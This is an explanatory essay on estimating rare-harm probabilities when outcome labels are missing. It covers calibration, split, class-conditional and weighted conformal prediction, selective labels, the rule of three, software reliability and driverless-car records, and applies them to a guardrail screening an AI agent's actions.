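# Missing outcome labels for rare harms and untaken actions

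## Calibration, conformal prediction and the two kinds of missing outcome

A harm label records whether an action led to a particular harm, such as whether a loan ended in default, a released defendant missed a court date, or a software agent's command destroyed data. The only direct way to check predicted probabilities of harm is to compare them with these labels, but two kinds of label are missing. The worst harms have occurred rarely or never, so the records contain few or no examples of them. And an action that somebody blocked, or passed over in favour of another, has no outcome to record. Doctors, lenders and courts have long faced both problems. They matter for AI safety because several proposals depend on computing the probability that an AI system's next action will do harm.

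### Calibration

A forecast of 10% fits either outcome of a single case, so checking it takes many cases at once. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the cases to which it gives 10%, about 10% happen, and the same holds at 1% or 60%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, put this as an equation. Write X for the recorded features of a case, Y for its outcome (1 if the harm happened, 0 if not) and f(X) for the model's probability. The model is perfectly calibrated if

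P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

No real model meets this exactly, so practitioners measure the shortfall. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average distance between f(X) and the frequency of harm among cases with that value of f(X). To estimate it, they sort the predictions into bins. Suppose one bin holds 200 actions with predicted probabilities near 10%, and 30 of those actions did harm. The gap in that bin is about five percentage points, and it is weighted by the bin's share of all cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the binned figure can be arbitrarily far from the unbinned one. The simplest standard repair for a badly calibrated model replaces its output in each bin with the frequency of harm in that bin. Both the measurement and the repair require labelled cases.

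A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If one action in a thousand does harm, a model that gives every action a 0.1% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which actions to block.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators introduced, gives a set of possible outcomes for each new case. It uses past errors to make the set large enough to contain the true outcome with a frequency that the user chooses. The probability that the set contains the true outcome is called its coverage. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, in which the analyst splits the data and keeps one part out of training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure, which starts with a trained model,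 n labelled cases not used in training, and an acceptable error rate α.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when outcome y fits badly with the model's prediction for case x. For a yes-or-no outcome, one common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to y.
2. Compute the score of each of the n labelled cases, using the outcome that occurred.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call it q.
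4. For a new case, put into the prediction set every outcome whose score is no greater than q.

Suppose nine executed actions have known outcomes, the error rate is α = 0.2, and the actions' scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. The score of 0.95 belongs to an action that did harm after the model had given harm a probability of only 5%. Since (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off q is the eighth smallest score, 0.60, and the prediction set includes any outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. A new action with a predicted harm probability of 7% gets the set {no harm}. At 70%, the set is {harm}. At 45%, the set contains both outcomes, which marks the case as undecided.

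The guarantee assumes that the nine labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it falls at or below the eighth smallest of the nine with probability at least 8/10. In general, the coverage is at least 1−α, and when no two scores tie it is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the resulting sets are large and uninformative. It does require that the n cases have true labels and that the new case comes from the same source as they did, and a blocked action meets neither condition.

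Very small error rates require very many labelled cases. When α is below 1/(n+1), step 3 requires a score ranked higher than n. No such score exists, so the set has to include every possible outcome. For an error rate of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 labelled cases before it can exclude any outcome.

The coverage is also marginal, meaning that it is an average over random draws of the labelled cases. For independent cases with untied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a particular set of labelled cases exactly follows a Beta distribution with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). In the nine-case example, the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is about 12 points. With 1,000 labelled cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

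The coverage guarantee also averages over new cases, which is a bigger problem for anyone worried about harm. Coverage can be systematically too low in one group and too high in another while overall coverage stays on target. If one action in a thousand does harm, giving every action the set {no harm} achieves 99.9% coverage but misses every harm. An analyst can calibrate separately within a modest number of groups if each has enough labels, but this fix doesn't extend to individual cases. Lei and Candès (2020) note in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* that, without assumptions about how outcomes depend on features, no method can guarantee coverage at each value of the features and still give informative intervals.

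### Potential outcomes and selective labels

The notation so far has a single Y for each case, but discussing actions that nobody took requires more than one. A potential outcome, written Y(a), is what would happen in a given case if somebody took action a. Every case has one potential outcome for each available action, and we can observe at most one of them. A guardrail is a check that blocks a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The relevant potential outcome for a guardrail is Y(execute), which is 1 if executing the action would do harm and 0 if not. We observe it if the action is executed, but not if the guardrail blocks the action.

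How the decisions were made determines whether the visible outcomes can be used to predict the hidden ones. The propensity is the probability that the decision rule takes a given action in a given situation. Positivity means that every action of interest has a propensity above zero in every relevant situation. Lei and Candès also assume ignorability, which means that among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes. Under that assumption, cases with and without labels differ only in their mix of features, and a weighted form of conformal prediction can correct for the difference. A guardrail with a fixed threshold violates positivity by design. The propensity of execution is one below the threshold and zero above it, so the outcome of executing an action above it is never observed.

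Selective labels are outcome labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision let through. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and their co-authors named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as the leading example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges do not release defendants at random, so a model's accuracy on released defendants may differ from its accuracy on all defendants. The same problem complicates the comparison of judges with an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), because all the data for the comparison came from earlier judges' decisions.

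Some cases have no realistic chance of ever receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of an offender who is legally ineligible for bail, and argues that positivity is often an unreasonable assumption when experts decide which cases get labels. Experts may also act on unrecorded information, such as a defendant's manner in court, in which case ignorability fails too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single value for a model's performance, rather than a range, by assuming both that labels are missing at random among comparable cases (ignorability) and that every kind of case has a propensity safely above zero (positivity).

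A log of executed actions can show what a stricter guardrail would have prevented, but not what a looser one would have let happen. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

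In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered under continued treatment, because of a decision to withdraw or limit life support or another fatal complication. Researchers have often labeled such patients as non-recoveries. According to Shen and colleagues, models trained on these labels largely learn when physicians tend to stop treatment. A good prediction would have mattered most for these patients, but Shen and colleagues write that calibration against labels is undefined for them.

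### What a longer log would change

Harms too rare to have been recorded and actions that nobody took both leave gaps in the data, but collecting more data affects the two gaps differently. If a catastrophe follows one executed action in a million, a log of ten million executed actions will almost certainly contain a few. Waiting for those catastrophes may be intolerable, and the world may change in the meantime, but each new executed action still provides some information about the rate.

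For blocked actions that is not so. The overall probability that a proposed action would do harm if executed splits into two parts:

P(Y(execute) = 1) = P(Y(execute) = 1 | executed) × P(executed) + P(Y(execute) = 1 | blocked) × P(blocked).

A longer log gives more precise estimates of the share of actions executed, the share blocked and the rate of harm among the executed ones, but no information about the rate of harm among the blocked ones. Any given log, whatever its length, is equally probable whether every blocked action would have been disastrous or every one would have been harmless. Distinguishing the two cases requires an assumption or a different kind of data.

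A model trained on many labelled cases can still rank unlabelled cases worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) fine-tuned three models to predict which emergency patients would receive a stent or bypass after an invasive examination of their coronary arteries. The models were trained on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients who had that examination. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among the examined patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 when predicting major cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients.

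Untested patients have no coronary diagnosis, so the two groups had different outcome measures. That difference might explain some of the drop but is unlikely to explain the reversal. Schubert and colleagues used a separate set of examined patients to train further models, each on a single form of the disease, and tested them all on the same untested patients against the same 30-day events. A model trained on complete artery blockage, which tends to show on the recording, scored 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often does not show, scored 0.310.

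Their explanation is that doctors act on evidence the model never receives. A patient with a normal-looking recording usually gets the invasive examination only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among examined patients, a normal-looking recording is therefore associated with disease that the recording cannot reveal. The size of the effect can be calculated from the settings of their simulation. For the most harmless-looking recording, the odds of hidden disease are about six times the population's odds among tested patients and about a fifth of the population's odds among untested patients. For the most alarming recording, being tested makes no difference to the odds. A model that has learned the tested group correctly will therefore rate some harmless-looking recordings as dangerous, and those ratings will be wrong for the untested patients.

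The simulation also rules out a shortage of data as the cause. Schubert and colleagues computed the tested group's risks directly from the known probabilities, which is equivalent to training on an unlimited sample, and the AUROC among untested patients still fell to 0.38 under the most selective testing. The reversal occurred only when testing was selective and a large share of disease was invisible to the model. In milder settings, the scores stayed above chance. But an analyst who has only the tested patients' labels cannot tell which situation applies.

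The two kinds of missing outcome also overlap. A guardrail blocks the actions it rates as most dangerous, so if its ratings are at all accurate, a disproportionate share of the worst potential outcomes will be among the blocked actions. A log may therefore contain no catastrophes because they are rare or because the guardrail stopped them.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and guardrails

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems carry a quantitative safety guarantee made from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They think testing alone is too weak because testers can miss serious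 failures. ChatGPT, for example, was evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The guarantee, however, is only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% when ε is one in a million and 37% when it is one in a thousand. Comparing the world model's predictions with events can inform ε only for actions that people have allowed and harms that have occurred, but much of the guarantee's purpose is to cover untaken actions and harms that have not occurred. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. One approach they outline is Bayesian inference over many possible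 world models, which would let a bound on harm depend partly on the model instead of on harm labels.

A guardrail needs no formal proof, but its probabilities must be calibrated at and above the blocking threshold, where executed actions cannot check them. If the guardrail underestimates a common harm, it lets harmful actions through, and its operators can correct it once the harms appear in the log. But when it overestimates a harm, it blocks harmless actions, and nothing in the log reveals the mistake. Retraining on the log does not help, because the log contains no outcomes for blocked actions. Adding those actions to the training data as harmful would be worse, since the guardrail would learn to reproduce its own past decisions, much as the cardiac-arrest models learned when physicians stop treatment. Underestimates are also hard to detect when the harm is rare, because the first evidence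 of the error may be a catastrophe.

### A running example

For example, a company might use a guardrail to check the actions an AI agent proposes to take on its computer systems. The guardrail estimates each action's probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. The agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which the guardrail blocks 300 and the agent executes the other 9,700. Twelve of the executed actions cause minor harm, such as deleting a file that staff can restore from a backup. None causes a catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of all the company's customer records. For each blocked action, the log contains the proposal, its context and the estimated probability, but the entry for Y(execute) is empty. The company would like to know how likely a catastrophe is if it keeps operating the same way, and what would have happened if the 300 blocked actions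 had been executed.

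## The view that only observed outcomes can support a number

Reliability engineers faced the company's question long before AI agents existed. A flight-control program or a reactor's shutdown system may run for years without a disaster, but someone still has to decide how small a probability of disaster to certify. Many of these engineers hold that nobody can justify claiming a rate of harm far below the range that testing or operation has covered.

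### The rule of three

Suppose each executed action has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability that n actions in a row cause none is (1−p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes, and the usual convention rejects any p that would have produced one less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives is the solution of

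(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the company's 9,700 executed actions, the limit is 0.031%, or one catastrophe in about 3,200 actions.

That is weak assurance, because if the true rate were at the limit, the company should expect three catastrophes in its next 9,700 actions. To bring the limit down to one in a million, it would need about three million actions without a catastrophe. The limit also applies only to actions like those in the log, from the same agent, on similar tasks, behind the same guardrail. The 300 blocked actions have no observed outcomes, so n is zero for them. Since (1−p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is, their upper limit is 100%.

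The clean log is also weak evidence for one rate below the limit over another. If one action in 100,000 caused a catastrophe, there would be a 91% chance of seeing none in 9,700 actions. If the rate were one in a billion, the chance would be 99.999%. A clean log is therefore only 1.1 times as likely under the second rate as under the first, although the rates differ by a factor of 10,000. Anyone who states the smaller figure must be getting it from another source, and the engineers spend much of their case examining what that source could be.

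### Ultra-high reliability

The classic statements of this case date from 1993 and concern software. Civil aviation required each critical system to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, the requirement is reasonable, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

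In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a direct test would take. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight means one failure in about ten billion hours. Running a single copy of the system until it first failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years.

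Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate from the improvement in software as developers repair it during testing. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over its first six bugs, roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They calculated that, if the line stayed straight far beyond the data, the program would meet the aviation requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

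Redundancy can support a much lower estimate of the failure rate if the redundant programs fail independently. For example, if three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million, independence would make the chance that two or more fail together about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested for independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail.

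Even a long test might not reveal that two software versions tend to fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still most likely produce no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. A company that adds a second guardrail to the first could make the same mistake. If each guardrail misses one dangerous action in 100, the pair misses one in 10,000 only if the misses are independent, and two guardrails built on similar models may well miss the same actions.

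Littlewood and Strigini examined the remaining sources of confidence with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it on the evidence. With a prior that treats all failure rates alike, the probability that a program runs for a further time t, after running for a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. They concede that this prior is unrealistic, so they also asked what an assessor would have to believe in advance to conclude, after the same test, that the program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the assessor had to put that chance at 46% before the test began, so 1,000 hours without failure raised it by only four percentage points.

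Separate evidence, such as a development method's good track record, could justify a strong prior. But if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2), which is only 86% after five successes. Mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Bridge builders cover such errors with a safety margin, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software lacks that continuity because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, so success on similar combinations offers little reassurance.

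Faster testing can get round the time limit, because the calculation depends on the number of trials, not the number of years. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month in use, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A company could likewise run its guardrail on millions of stored proposals overnight. But somebody must also determine whether each answer was right, and for a blocked action that requires the missing harm label. Littlewood and Strigini, looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), agree that fast computers have made enormous simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs can be trusted.

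Littlewood and Strigini also say that, contrary to a common reading, their earlier article set no fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, below which a claimed failure rate is not credible. What an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence, and every claim should state a level of confidence. Some engineers they respect would stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because without probabilities nobody can compare one method of assurance with another, and because a calculation that shows little ground for confidence is still useful.

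Regulators have responded in different ways. The aviation software standard of the time set no numerical requirements for software errors and prescribed good practice instead. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. The nuclear approach suits the running example. If the company keeps a copy of its customer records where the agent cannot reach it, the company's safety no longer depends on a one-in-a-million claim about the guardrail.

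### The record of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) later applied this reasoning to driverless cars, calculating how far they would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the equation behind the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Reported injuries were more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the requirement falls to 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same cars would cover in about two months.

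Those are best cases, because they assume no failures. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. It came to 161 million miles for injuries and 11 billion for deaths. They concluded that test-driving could not establish the death rate before the cars went on sale.

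By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo chose the benchmark and adjusted it for where its cars drive and for unreported crashes, so the exact percentages depend on its choices. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. An effect that large can be detected in fewer than 161 million miles, and the evidence on injuries is now strong.

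The same record is barely large enough to start drawing conclusions about deaths. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The comparison would also be rough, because the national rate includes freeways and Waymo's figures exclude them. Waymo doesn't report a separate death rate, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Inferring that the cars cause few deaths because they cause so few serious injuries requires an assumption about how milder events relate to worse ones.

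Waymo's total also pools every version of its software. The company defends this as normal practice in road-safety research and points out that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group. Pooling is reasonable for an average over the whole period, but Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs applies to the version now on the road. A change can introduce a new fault of any size, and the direct way to gain confidence in the changed program is to run it for a long time. A company that replaces the model behind its agent has the same problem. Its 9,700 clean actions were taken by the old model, and counting them towards the new one requires an argument that the two behave alike.

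Waymo also accumulated these miles while carrying the public. In a September 2026 post, it estimated that at least 841 people had escaped injury, based on what human drivers would have done over the same distance. If the cars had been worse than human drivers, injuries over those miles would have revealed it. A company that cannot accept a harm happening even once cannot wait for observed outcomes before judging the risk.

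### Conformal prediction with few harmful cases

Conformal prediction does not avoid these limits, even though its guarantee holds for any model. The guarantee averages over all cases, so when harm is rare, a model that never predicts it can still meet the target. A guardrail's operator wants coverage among the harmful cases, meaning that a chosen share of the actions that would do harm get a prediction set that includes harm.

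Class-conditional conformal prediction provides this by calibrating each outcome separately. For harm, the analyst applies the split conformal procedure to only the m labelled cases in which harm occurred. A cut-off then exists only if α is at least 1/(m+1), which means that

m ≥ 1/α − 1.

An error rate of 10% requires at least nine harmful examples, and 1% requires at least 99. With fewer, every prediction set has to include harm, so a guardrail that blocked whenever the set included harm would block everything.

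The company has twelve examples of minor harm, so the smallest error rate it can choose is 1/13, or 7.7%. At that rate the cut-off is the largest of the twelve scores, which belongs to the harmful action that the model gave the lowest probability of harm. If that probability were 0.2%, every future action rated at 0.2% or more would get a set that includes harm, which could be a large share of the agent's ordinary work. At the current rate of minor harm, collecting 99 examples would take about 80,000 executed actions. The company has no examples of catastrophes, and 99 would have to happen before it had 99 examples.

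Even with 99 examples, 99% coverage is guaranteed only on average over possible calibration sets. When the cut-off is the largest of m scores, the probability that true coverage falls below some level c is cᵐ (if no scores tie). Setting cᵐ to 0.05 gives the equation behind the rule of three, with harmful cases in place of executed actions. For the company's twelve examples, c is 0.78, so one calibration in twenty would leave more than 22% of minor harms outside the sets. To be 95% sure of missing no more than 1% of these harms, an analyst needs 299 harmful examples.

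All twelve harms came from actions that the guardrail allowed, so the guarantee does not cover harms that blocked actions would have caused.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the count, which seems to leave out useful information if engineers have good reasons to trust a design. A full Bayesian analysis uses those reasons but requires a complete prior distribution, and Littlewood and Strigini's example shows how easily the prior can determine the whole result. Littlewood, Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London later developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

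Suppose an assessor is willing to say, before seeing the log, that with probability θ the catastrophe rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The company wants to claim that the rate is no higher than a less ambitious value p*. The worst prior consistent with the assessor's statement places the whole of θ exactly at ε, where a clean log is least likely among the rates it allows. It places the remaining 1−θ just above p*, where the claim is false but a clean log does the least to expose it. After n actions without a catastrophe, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

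θ(1−ε)ⁿ / [θ(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most one in a million, and the company wants to claim a rate of at most one in 10,000. With n = 9,700 clean actions, the formula gives 96% confidence in that claim. For 95% confidence, this assessor needs about 7,500 clean actions, while the rule of three requires about 30,000. (The assessor's confidence is a belief about the rate, and the rule of three's describes how often a procedure errs.) The saving depends entirely on the prior. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 29,700 clean actions, nearly as many as with no prior.

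The log also raises confidence only in claims about rates near its own scale. If the company wanted to claim a rate of one in a million, p* would equal ε, the two powers in the formula would cancel, and confidence would stay at 90% however many clean actions it logged. To raise it further, the assessor would have to state some belief about still lower rates.

One such belief is that the catastrophe rate is exactly zero, because the design contains no fault that could cause one. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development and formal proof are evidence for this kind of perfection rather than for any particular small rate. If an assessor gives perfection a 50% probability, even the worst prior implies at least an 83% chance of another 9,700 actions without a catastrophe, and at least a 50% chance for a run of any length. Under the prior that treats all rates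 alike, the chance is 50% for 9,700 actions and falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Perfection may be a reasonable hypothesis for a nuclear protection program of a few lines, but it is much harder to believe of an agent that can compose any command and whose guardrail only estimates probabilities.

The 90% in the earlier example also needs a source. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, an assessor who started with no opinion would need eight comparable systems that had all met the one-in-a-million standard. Showing that just one system meets it takes about three million clean actions. The assessor can use expert judgement about the design instead, but then the claim depends mostly on that judgement. The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated, so if the stated belief is too optimistic, the result will be too.

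It also assumes, as the rule of three does, that the rate is constant, actions are independent, future work resembles the past, and somebody would notice a catastrophe. The prior concerns a single rate for executed actions. Unlike a Bayesian model of the world, it does not describe how particular actions lead to harm. If the company raised the blocking threshold so that the agent could execute some of the 300 blocked actions, neither the clean log nor the prior about the old rate would cover them.

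## The view that logged outcomes can be reweighted to cover other actions

Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, think a log can support claims about some actions that nobody took, although counting failures gives no information about them. If a guardrail blocks an action but allows a similar one at another time, the outcome of the allowed action is evidence about the blocked one. The log contains too few such outcomes, so the analyst gives each of them extra weight.

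### Inverse propensity weighting

Suppose the company's guardrail had flagged the 375 of 10,000 proposals above its threshold, let the agent execute a randomly chosen fifth of them, and blocked the rest. The log would still contain 300 blocked actions and 9,700 executed ones, but 75 of the executed actions would be flagged ones. Suppose also that three of the twelve minor harms came from those 75 and the other nine from the 9,625 unflagged actions.

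Flagged actions now have a propensity of 0.2, so each executed one represents five proposals, itself and four that the guardrail blocked. The estimated number of harms if the agent had executed everything is 9 + (3 × 5) = 24, or 0.24% of proposals. The unweighted log gives 0.12%. For the 300 blocked actions alone, the estimate is 3 × 4 = 12 harms.

In general, write e(x) for the propensity of execution among actions with features x, and let T be 1 if the agent executed the action and 0 if not. Then

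E[Y(execute)] = E[T × Y / e(X)].

Only a fraction e(x) of the actions with features x have an outcome in the log, so dividing each logged outcome by e(x) compensates for the missing ones. The formula requires ignorability and positivity. Ignorability is easier to defend for an automated guardrail than for a judge or a doctor, because it holds by design if the guardrail's decision depends only on recorded features and a random draw. It can fail if a human reviewer approves some of the flagged actions, and weighting cannot remove the resulting bias.

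Weighting also adds no labels. Three harms among the 75 flagged actions that the agent executed give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 11% for the harm rate of flagged actions, or between 2 and 34 of the 300 blocked ones. The log contains no catastrophes, so the weighted estimate of their rate is zero whatever the propensities. The rule of three, applied to the same 75 actions, gives an upper limit of about 4%, or 12 catastrophes among the 300 blocked actions.

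### Weighted conformal prediction

A weighted average estimates how many blocked actions would have done harm, but a guardrail has to decide about one action at a time. For this purpose, Lei and Candès combine the same weights with conformal prediction. Under ignorability, executed actions differ from all proposed actions only in their mix of features, a difference that statisticians call covariate shift. By Bayes' rule, the features of executed actions have the distribution

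p(x | executed) = e(x) × p(x) / P(executed),

so the ratio of the two distributions is

p(x) / p(x | executed) = P(executed) / e(x).

The numerator is the same for every case and cancels in the next step, leaving a weight of 1/e(x). If the analyst is interested only in blocked actions, the same calculation gives a weight of (1−e(x))/e(x), which is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the flagged actions above.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues had shown in 2019 how to run conformal prediction with weights of this kind. The procedure changes the split conformal method only where it picks the cut-off:

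1. Give each labelled case in the calibration set the weight 1/e(x), and give the new case its own weight in the same way.
2. Divide every weight by the total, including the new case's weight. Assign the new case's share to a score of infinity, because its real score is unknown.
3. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares until they reach 1−α. The score at that point is the cut-off.

The probability that a given case among the n+1 is the new one is proportional to its weight. If the weights are equal, the new case is equally likely to take any rank, as in the ordinary method. If the analyst knows the propensities, as in a randomised trial, coverage is at least 1−α for any number of cases, even with a poor prediction model.

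For example, suppose the logged weights sum to 400 and the target coverage is 90%. A new action with a propensity of 0.05 has a weight of 20, so the infinite score gets 20/420, or 4.8%, of the total weight. The logged scores get the other 95.2%, which exceeds 90%, so the interval is finite. A new action with a propensity of 0.01 has a weight of 100, so the logged scores get only 400/500, or 80%. The running total then reaches 90% only at the infinite score, and the interval is unbounded. For a yes-or-no harm label, the equivalent of an unbounded interval is the set {harm, no harm}.

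At 90% coverage, the set in this example is informative only if the new action's weight is at most 400/9, or about 44, which corresponds to a propensity of 2.25%. At 99% coverage the limit falls to 400/99, or about 4, so any action with a propensity below about 25% gets an uninformative set. More data raises the limit, because the weights of executed actions add up, on average, to the number of proposals. For the action with a propensity of 0.01, the calibration set would need about 900 proposals at 90% coverage and about 9,900 at 99%.

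### Actions that the guardrail always blocks

No amount of data helps when the propensity is zero. The weight is then infinite, so the infinite score receives all of the normalized weight and the prediction set contains every possible outcome. Lei and Candès point out that their guarantee still holds in this case, but only because such a set always includes the true outcome. The company's real guardrail has a fixed threshold, so all 300 blocked actions have zero propensity and get the set {harm, no harm}.

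That is the right answer, but the analyst gets it only by using the true propensity. Analysts often estimate propensities with a smooth model such as logistic regression, which never gives exactly zero. If the model gave a blocked action a propensity of 0.05, the procedure could return a confident-looking set with no relevant outcomes behind it. The company can avoid this mistake by taking the propensities from the guardrail's rule. It could also assume that actions rated just above the threshold behave like those just below it, but weighting provides no evidence for that assumption about how harm varies with the rating.

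### Estimated propensities

Lei and Candès prove that when analysts have to estimate propensities, the guaranteed coverage falls from 1−α to 1−α−Δ. Here Δ is half the average absolute error in the weights, after scaling so that the true weights average one. An average error of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 85%, which may be tolerable. The same error lowers a 99.9% guarantee to 94.9%, which permits 51 times as many misses. Very high coverage therefore requires almost exact propensities. The guarantee also assumes a fixed logging rule, so a guardrail that changes in response to its own log needs different methods.

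Lei and Candès show that their method is doubly robust, which gives some protection against errors in the propensities. With enough data, it reaches the target coverage if either the propensities or the predicted intervals for outcomes are accurate. Accurate propensities correct the mix of cases, as above. If instead the model's 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes for every kind of case, the cut-off comes out the same whatever weights the analyst uses.

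This protection is limited for harm labels. The outcome half of the proof assumes a continuous outcome, such as a financial loss. Both halves assume that the average of 1/e(X) is finite, which rules out a guardrail that always blocks some actions. A good outcome model might still happen to be right about those actions, but no one could confirm this from the log.

Lei and Candès tested the method on simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, with 10 or 100 features. They built 95% intervals for 10,000 new cases, and in all eight settings close to 95% of the intervals contained the true outcome. Bayesian additive regression trees, a standard method, also reached 95% coverage when the noise was constant, but fell short when it varied between cases. The propensities in these simulations lay between 0.25 and 0.5, so no case had a weight more than twice another's. A log in which some actions were rarely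 allowed would be a much harder test.

The weights are harder to estimate when there are more than two possible actions. Ge, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments*, simulated three treatments and compared ways of estimating the weights from 6,000 cases. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave some cases extreme weights, and its coverage varied widely between runs. Logistic regression's coverage was steadier but fell below the 90% target when the noise was complicated. Coverage stayed closest to 90% with their own method, which estimates the ratio between two treatment groups' feature distributions directly, without propensities.

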